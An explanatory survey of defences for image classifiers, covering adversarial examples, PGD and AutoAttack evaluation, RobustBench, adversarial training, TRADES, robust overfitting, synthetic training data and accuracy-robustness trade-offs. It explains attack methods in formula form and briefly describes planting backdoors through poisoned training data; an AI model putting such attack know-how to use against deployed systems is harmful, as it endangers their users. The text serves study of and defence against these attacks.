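# Adversarial training, input augmentation and network pruning as defences for neural networks

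## What are these defences meant to stop, and how is success measured?

A neural network that classifies images takes in a grid of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue) and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as cat or truck. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by to compute those scores, until the correct class scores highest for most of a large set of labelled pictures. The trained network usually works well on new pictures of the same kind, but it can fail badly when somebody alters a picture, when bad weather or a bad camera degrades it, or when somebody has tampered with the training. Researchers have tried adversarial training, added noise and pruning as remedies.

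An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes one ordinary network for comparison. That network correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test pictures, but 0.00% when an attack changes them by about 3% of the brightness range.

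Ordinary corruptions, such as fog, motion blur and sensor noise, occur without an attacker. The standard test comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which applies 75 corruptions, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, to photographs from the ImageNet collection.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small yellow square in the corner of a picture. The attacker typically plants it by adding mislabelled pictures with the trigger to the training data. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

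Adversarial training means training on inputs that an attack has altered to fool the current model, and it was designed to defend against adversarial examples. Noise augmentation means training on copies of the inputs with random noise added, mostly to protect against corruptions. The related method of randomized smoothing predicts by majority vote over many noisy copies of an input and is meant to defend against adversarial examples. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole neurons. It was originally meant only to make networks smaller, but people later tried it against both adversarial examples and backdoors.

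A defence against one threat may not protect against another. Croce and colleagues added the heaviest grade of fog to 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks hardened against adversarial examples managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, because adversarial training does help on average across all the corruption types.

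### What the attacker may do

Calling a model robust means little without saying what it is robust against. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask that every defence come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness.

The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For images, the attacker's capability is nearly always defined by a limit on the size of the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the overall length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

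A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours in 32 × 32 pixels. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets an attacker move every number up or down by at most eight of 256 brightness levels. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of it to move a single number by half its range, or spread it evenly and move each number by about 2.3 levels.

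These budgets are a convenience, and Carlini and colleagues call such threat models highly limited. They point out that a malware author can rewrite a file as heavily as they like as long as the malware still works. They defend the practice, arguing that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. They also exclude backdoors from such tests. Work on backdoors needs a separate measure, the attack success rate, which in this context is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

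A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker does not, and may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs, or may build a substitute model and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the target. The white-box assumption is the default because of Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography: assume that the enemy knows the design, and keep secret only something easily replaced, like a key.

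### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier computes a linear score, w·x, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change every number by at most ε. The best move is to push each number up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each number then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the total shift is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

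If 3,072 equal weights have an overall length of 1, each weight is 1/√3072, about 0.018, and they sum to about 55.4. Raising one input number by ε = 8/255 raises the score by less than 0.0006, but raising all 3,072 by that amount raises it by about 1.74. If each number instead moved up or down by 8/255 on a coin toss, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.03, some 55 times less. This is why a model can withstand random noise but fail under an attack of the same size.

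The effect grows with image size. An ImageNet photograph at 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same calculation with half the budget, 4/255, gives a shift of about 6.1.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on logistic regression, a purely linear classifier. Their classifier's error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% after the worst change at ε = 0.25. They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave too linearly, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends markedly more in the attack direction than in a random one. The sum above is therefore exact for a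 linear score but only a rough guide to a deep network.

### From one step to many

Rough or not, the guide yields an attack. Training relies on a loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each number in the picture, the direction that raises the loss and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every number by the full budget in that direction:

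$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. It costs one gradient computation. If the loss bends on the way, though, a single long step can land somewhere harmless.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

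$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any number more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. In the ℓ2 version, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and if the whole change is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

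Measurements by Mądry and colleagues on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all with a perturbation budget of 8/255, show how much the choice of attack matters.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy trained only on unaltered pictures | 86.0% |

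Every row tests the same network. Someone who ran only the last attack would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, is easy to measure. Evaluators also want to know the share it classifies correctly under every allowed change, but computing this exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, and exact methods do not scale to large networks. Random sampling is no substitute because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

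Researchers therefore estimate robustness from above or below. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a stated attack, is an upper bound because a better attack might cause more errors. Certified accuracy, the share for which a proof rules out any successful change within the budget, is a lower bound. The two are occasionally close. For one network trained for certification on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) cites a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3 and reports a robust accuracy of 93.96% under its own attacks. The gap is usually far wider, and most published figures are robust accuracies without a certified lower bound.

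An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's strength. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, but had tested with FGSM alone. No classifier could truly score that, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square. A subtler problem is gradient masking, where a defence makes the model's gradients useless for finding ways to fool it but leaves the model as easy to fool as before. Attacks can also fail because of software faults. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues compared 102 attacks by how closely each came to the best result found by all of them combined. The same attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another.

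Some flawed evaluations of robustness are easy to catch. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that attacks with many steps succeed more often than attacks with one, that allowing larger perturbations breaks more inputs, and that allowing very large ones reduces accuracy to the level of random guessing. If an attack that ignores gradients succeeds more often than one that uses them, the gradients are probably masked.

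### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that testers wouldn't have to tune it. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with steps of 2ε and check progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, they halve the step size and return to the best point found so far.

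The two versions differ in the loss. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a model is extremely confident. The other uses the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong class's, divided by a spread among the top scores, so multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change the loss. On one 2019 defence, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy version and 41.16% under the other. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that flips the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses random search instead of gradients, with at most 5,000 queries.

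AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. For example, two attacks that each fool a different half of the images would leave 50% accuracy when run separately but 0% when combined. On 49 published models, with the same settings throughout, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those.

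Croce and Hein offer this as a minimum test. A fixed set of attacks cannot anticipate every defence, so evaluators also want an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is fully specified, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. Even a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack may miss a defence's weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known techniques to get past thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which their inventors had already tested adaptively. The inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot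 be automated.

### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench is a compromise between the two approaches. It runs AutoAttack on everything, at fixed budgets, and keeps out the kinds of model on which AutoAttack is least reliable. Croce and colleagues set three conditions for entry:

- The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. A step that rounds the input to a few levels, for example, is flat almost everywhere, so gradient attacks get no direction from it. An attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but has to choose it afresh for each defence.
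- The model must give the same output every time for the same input. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and it blurs what robust accuracy even means when the answer may change from one run to the next. Averaging gradients over many runs often helps the attacker, though not always enough.
- The model must not solve an optimisation problem while it predicts, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

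These rules exist because defences that break them often only make gradient attacks harder, without making the model much harder to fool. According to the project page, methods with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing, are exempt. Entrants must also publish a paper and provide the trained model, or have their entry labelled "unverified".

A defence can meet the rules and still have its robustness overestimated. One admitted defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and zeroes the rest, so its output scores jump at the slightest change of input. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Square Attack caused most of the drop, which is a sign of masked gradients, and when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy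 by more than 0.2 points. RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks from outside researchers and aims to list the best known estimate for each model, whoever found it.

The single fixed budget is another weakness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Adversarial Frontiers* and found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. They also object that AutoAttack doesn't indicate how far it is from the worst case, and that RobustBench has no test for sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by a lot. Their own results are fairly reassuring about AutoAttack's strength, at least for ℓ∞, where it came within 2% of the best result from their whole pool of attacks on each of the 30 models they tried. For ℓ2 it fell short by as much as 6%.

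## How does adversarial training work, and how much robustness does it give?

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training replaces each picture's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

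Here δ is the attacker's change to picture x, and E is the average over pictures. The attack chooses δ to maximise the loss, and training adjusts the network to minimise the average of that maximum, hence the name min-max objective. If the worst-case loss for a picture is close to zero, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it. PGD only approximates the maximum during training, so a better attack may still succeed.

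### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues repeated the following steps over and over:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. For each picture, start from a random point within the budget of 8/255 and take seven PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the current network's loss.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, holding the altered pictures fixed.

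Each batch needs a new attack, because updating the weights changes which alterations work best. One random start per picture is enough, since every picture gets a new one on the next pass through the data.

The update in step 4 ignores the fact that the worst alteration depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima by showing that an update computed at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds here, because the network's function has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Even so, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

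They also checked whether PGD was missing much worse alterations by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses and no outliers. Rare, much worse alterations could still exist, but gradient methods seem unlikely to find them.

The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step FGSM at a large budget, the network fitted the narrow set of alterations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD gave every digit the same label, although the same networks classified digits accurately after ordinary training. A larger network reached 98.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts at ε = 0.3.

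### A step worked by hand

A linear classifier with two inputs is a simple example because a formula gives the worst change to the input, so PGD isn't needed. Suppose the weights are w = (2, −1), the input is x = (0.6, 0.2) with label y = +1, and ε = 0.1. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right, and here it is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.0.

The attacker moves each input number by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which gives (0.5, 0.3). The margin falls to 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), rises from 0.313 to 0.403.

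The drop of 0.3 is ε times the summed sizes of the weights, as in the earlier formula for linear scores. Putting that formula into the loss removes the inner maximum altogether:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ln\big(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|)\big)\Big].$$

We now update the weights once, with a step size of 1. An ordinary update, computed at the original input, gives w = (2.161, −0.946). An adversarial update, computed at (0.5, 0.3), gives w = (2.166, −0.900). Both change the first weight by almost the same amount, but the adversarial update shrinks the second nearly twice as much. The second weight was pulling this input towards the wrong answer, and the attacker had exploited it. The worst-case margin rises from 0.7 to 0.813 after the adversarial update and to 0.797 after the ordinary one.

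The sum in the formula acts as a penalty on large weights, but the penalty fades once an input's worst-case margin is wide, because the loss is then almost flat and the input hardly affects the weights.

### The TRADES loss

The min-max objective measures the network's performance only on attacked pictures. A popular alternative, TRADES, has separate terms for accuracy and stability, so a designer can choose how much of one to give up for the other. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) starts from the identity that the error rate under attack equals the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where the answer changes.

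In one artificial example, accuracy on ordinary inputs conflicts completely with robustness to attack. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches from each interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that learns the pattern perfectly makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can always push an input into the next interval, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is useless, but it is wrong only half the time, attacked or not, so its error under attack is lower.

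For real networks the TRADES loss is

$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and D measures how far two such lists disagree. Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for D and wrote the weight as 1/λ. Later work usually writes it as β and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).

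The attack in this loss is designed to change the network's answer, whether or not that answer was right. It therefore needs no label, which later made it easy to train on unlabelled pictures. The attack begins by adding a tiny amount of random noise, because the gradient is zero at the unaltered picture, where the disagreement between the network's answers to the original and altered pictures is at its minimum.

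With β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. Raising β pushes the decision boundary away from the training pictures, at a price. For a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues measured these accuracies, using 20-step PGD for the attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing β from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about five points and raises robust accuracy by six. With a larger network and β = 6, they reported 56.61% robust accuracy under the same kind of attack, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Most of that difference turned out to come from something other than the new loss.

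### Robust overfitting

Deep networks usually do no worse on new pictures when they are trained for longer, even after they fit the training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training breaks this pattern, an effect they call robust overfitting. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout training. Robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures), when the schedule first cut the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training pictures kept dropping.

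Robust accuracy peaked during adversarial training and then declined on every dataset tested, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. When a public ImageNet model was trained further at ε = 4/255, its robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Gentler learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline. Wider networks reached a higher peak, but their robust accuracy still declined afterwards.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out training images and keeping the weights from the epoch where it was highest. Holding out 1,000 images was enough. A smaller network trained this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best epoch chosen in hindsight. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES. The TRADES result had itself come from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end,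 its robust accuracy also fell, from 55.9% to 49.4%.

Two common ways of varying the training pictures did less well. Cutout blanks out a square of the picture, and MixUp blends two pictures and their labels. Without early stopping, Cutout ended at 51.2% and MixUp at 50.9%. Penalties on large weights did even worse.

Such methods became useful when combined with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final network. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that Cutout, MixUp and CutMix (which pastes a rectangle of one picture into another) all help once training also averages the weights. The best combination added 2.87 points to an earlier result of 57.20%, with no extra data. In the ablations of *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), averaging added up to 5.79 points when used with MixUp.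 This makes sense if averaging works best over a long run of good weights, because mixing pictures prolongs that run, which robust overfitting would otherwise cut short.

### More pictures, real and synthetic

Researchers still debate the cause of robust overfitting, but many believe that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures are too few for a network to learn to resist attacks. The effect of extra data supports this view. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from the internet, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier. Of all the remedies they tested, only this one, combined with early stopping, clearly beat early stopping alone, reaching a robust accuracy of 59.8%.

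Suitable extra pictures are not always available, so later work generates them. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used one trained only on CIFAR-10's training pictures. They specified the class of each picture to be generated, so every picture came with a label. For a set of one million, they generated five million and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Each training batch was 30% real pictures and 70% synthetic ones. An epoch still covered only 50,000 pictures, so it took no longer than before.

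The table shows their AutoAttack results for one network design trained for 400 epochs with different numbers of synthetic images. The middle column shows results at the epoch that early stopping would choose.

| Synthetic pictures | With early stopping | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
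| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With 500,000 synthetic images, robust overfitting disappears and early stopping no longer matters. Adding more helps little unless the network is larger or trains for longer. With 20 million images and larger batches, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without synthetic images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 did not help.

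Synthetic data also made older augmentation methods redundant. Wang and colleagues tried Cutout, CutMix and three more elaborate schemes while training with a million synthetic images, and none beat the usual random crops and flips. CutMix lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 63.35% to 62.81%. With the synthetic data, raising the TRADES weight β from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy by a percentage point, but raising it further to 8 lowered clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy.

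This works surprisingly well, given that the generator was trained on the same 50,000 pictures as the classifier. Picture quality partly explains why. When Wang and colleagues cut the generator's steps from 20 to 5, which made the pictures much less realistic, robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 57.78%, still higher than with no synthetic pictures. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) likewise found diffusion models far more helpful than generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator.

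The quality of the generated pictures may not be the only reason they help, though, and the question seems unsettled. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the generated pictures are hard to classify robustly, and that these teach the network most. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, cite evidence that synthetic pictures are generally easier to classify than real ones, and doubt that quality is the main factor.

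### The CIFAR-10 record

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) have the highest entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They kept nearly all of Wang and colleagues' recipe, including ten PGD steps per picture and TRADES with β = 5, but used a deeper network, better generators and 300 million synthetic pictures. They trained on seven synthetic pictures for each real one. Another network, which they trained on synthetic pictures alone, reached 71.7%.

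The table shows how the record got there. The robust figures are the best known estimates as of April 2026.

| Entry | Synthetic pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Rice and colleagues (early stopping) | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
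| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | 1 million | 88.50% | 64.58% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rises by about nine points from Mądry and colleagues' entry to the two below it. Early stopping made almost exactly the same difference in Wang and colleagues' experiment without synthetic data, where robust accuracy was 54.37% at the chosen epoch and 45.29% at the end of training. The networks and training details differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the early progress came from stopping training at the right moment. Most of the next twenty points came from more data, and from the larger networks and longer training that more data made worthwhile.

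Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy after 2020, so the later gains in robustness did not come from sacrificing clean accuracy. An attacker within the budget can overturn about half of the correct answers from Mądry and colleagues' network, but only about a fifth of those from the current leader. This is a large improvement but still a poor result for a security measure, because the current leader misclassifies more than a quarter of all attacked pictures, even though the pictures are tiny and there are only ten possible answers. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling.

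The apparent gains from MeanSparse, a step added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values, disappear under a better attack. Adding it to the leading network raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the combination as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. But an attack that replaces the step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowers the figure to 73.10%, below that of the original network. MeanSparse also appeared to raise another network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the better attack lowered it to 68.94%.

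The leaderboard listed 98 defended models for this budget in April 2026. Bunzel counted the same number in July, none of them from later than 2024.

Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model to guide the classifier's training as well as to generate pictures. While the classifier trains on an attacked picture, an extra term in the loss pulls its internal representation towards the one that the diffusion model computes for the unattacked picture with a little noise added. They discard the diffusion model after training, so predictions take no more computation than before. With 50 million synthetic pictures, this method raised the robust accuracy of a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) from 71.31% to 72.03% and its clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. This is slightly below the record, which used six times as many synthetic pictures.

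The method helps more when data is scarce. Without any synthetic images, it raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points and clean accuracy by 4.6. The benefit also seems to depend on what the diffusion model learned from generating images. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy was lower than when they left the term out.

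### Other budgets and datasets

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the task. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues reached 84.86% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with 95.54% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but a hundred classes, their best network reached 42.67% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 75.22% clean accuracy.

ImageNet has a thousand classes, and its usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The 30 defended models Bunzel counted average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy. Small design choices matter on this dataset. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) markedly improved robustness, mainly by replacing the network's first layer, which cuts the picture into patches, with a short series of convolutions (filters that slide over the picture).

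Huang and colleagues started from networks that had already learned from large collections of unlabelled pictures, then trained them adversarially on ImageNet. Adding four million synthetic pictures and their extra loss term gave these results under AutoAttack:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network | Adversarial training only | 71.91% | 49.40% |
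| ConvNeXt-B | With both additions | 76.30% | 56.42% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Adversarial training only | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| ViT-B/16 | With both additions | 76.86% | 55.53% |

The public ImageNet model that Rice and colleagues examined in 2020 had a best robust accuracy of 37.3% under PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

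## What does adversarial training cost in accuracy and computing?

Adversarially trained networks usually classify unaltered pictures less accurately than ordinary ones, and they take several times as much computing to train. On CIFAR-10 the loss has become small, with the current leader on RobustBench only about a percentage point behind an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 the most robust entry classifies only 75.22% of unaltered pictures correctly. Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable.

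### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised an artificial task that no classifier can perform both very accurately and very robustly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

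With p = 0.95, the first input matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the other d inputs is a random number with mean ηy and a standard deviation of 1. When η is small, any one of them is nearly useless for predicting the label, but their average is very reliable. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, for example, the average has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

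An attacker who can change every input by ε = 2η = 0.06 can move that average to −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on it is then right only 0.1% of the time. A change of that size barely affects the first input, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. The limit exists because the attack makes inputs from class +1 whose first number is +1 (95% of that class) look exactly like unattacked inputs from class −1 whose first number is wrong (5% of class −1). A classifier has to give the same answer to inputs it cannot tell apart, so for each point of accuracy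 it gains on class −1 by getting the second group right, it loses 19 points of robust accuracy on class +1. More training data would not help, because the conflict is a property of the task.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the numerical example above, a typical attacked input is millions of times more likely to come from the other class than from its original class, so the attack has arguably changed the correct class and not just fooled the classifier.

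### Limited data or a bad definition?

Real pictures may not resemble this task. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 training picture to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. In three other datasets, the distances were at least three times the usual budget, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures.

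If every picture of one class is more than 2ε from every picture of another, a perfect classifier exists in principle. It assigns each input to the nearest class, and a change of ε is too small to alter the result. But building this classifier would require every possible picture of each class, while a network has to learn from a sample.

The networks that Yang and colleagues trained did worse on new pictures than on their training pictures. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its training pictures correctly but only 83.51% of test pictures. Under PGD attack, the gap was far wider, with accuracy of about 93% on training pictures and 43.51% on test pictures. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap. Adding it to TRADES at β = 6 raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

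*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* explains how a shortage of data can cause a conflict between robustness and accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists. A simplified version of its example has two inputs, and the correct output equals the first, so the true weights are (1, 0). Training selects the smallest weights that fit the data, which are (0, 0) when there is no data. Adding one correctly labelled example, the input (1, 1) with output 1, changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5). The first weight improves, but the second becomes wrong. In this example, if the second input's variance is more than three times that of the first, predictions get worse on average, even though the added example was correct. Enough further examples would bring the weights to (1, 0) and remove the harm.

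Attacked pictures are extra examples of this sort, so if the explanation is right, more data should reduce the loss of clean accuracy. The evidence is mixed. In the same paper, the loss shrank on CIFAR-10 as the number of labelled pictures grew. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training pictures and reduced it with many. This pattern was clearest on MNIST.

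Unlabelled pictures helped more clearly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* also reports a test that used 500,000 of them, labelled by an ordinary network as in Rice and colleagues' experiment. Adding these pictures to PGD training raised its clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training without the extra pictures still had a higher clean accuracy, 95.2%.

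Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the way robust error is defined. The min-max objective rewards a network for giving the same class probabilities everywhere within the budget. If the true probabilities vary slightly from one altered picture to the next, the objective penalises even a classifier that outputs them exactly. Pang and colleagues propose comparing the network's probabilities for each altered picture with the true probabilities for that altered picture. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real pictures, so they proved bounds that don't require them, and in practice they replaced the usual measure of disagreement in the loss with squared error.

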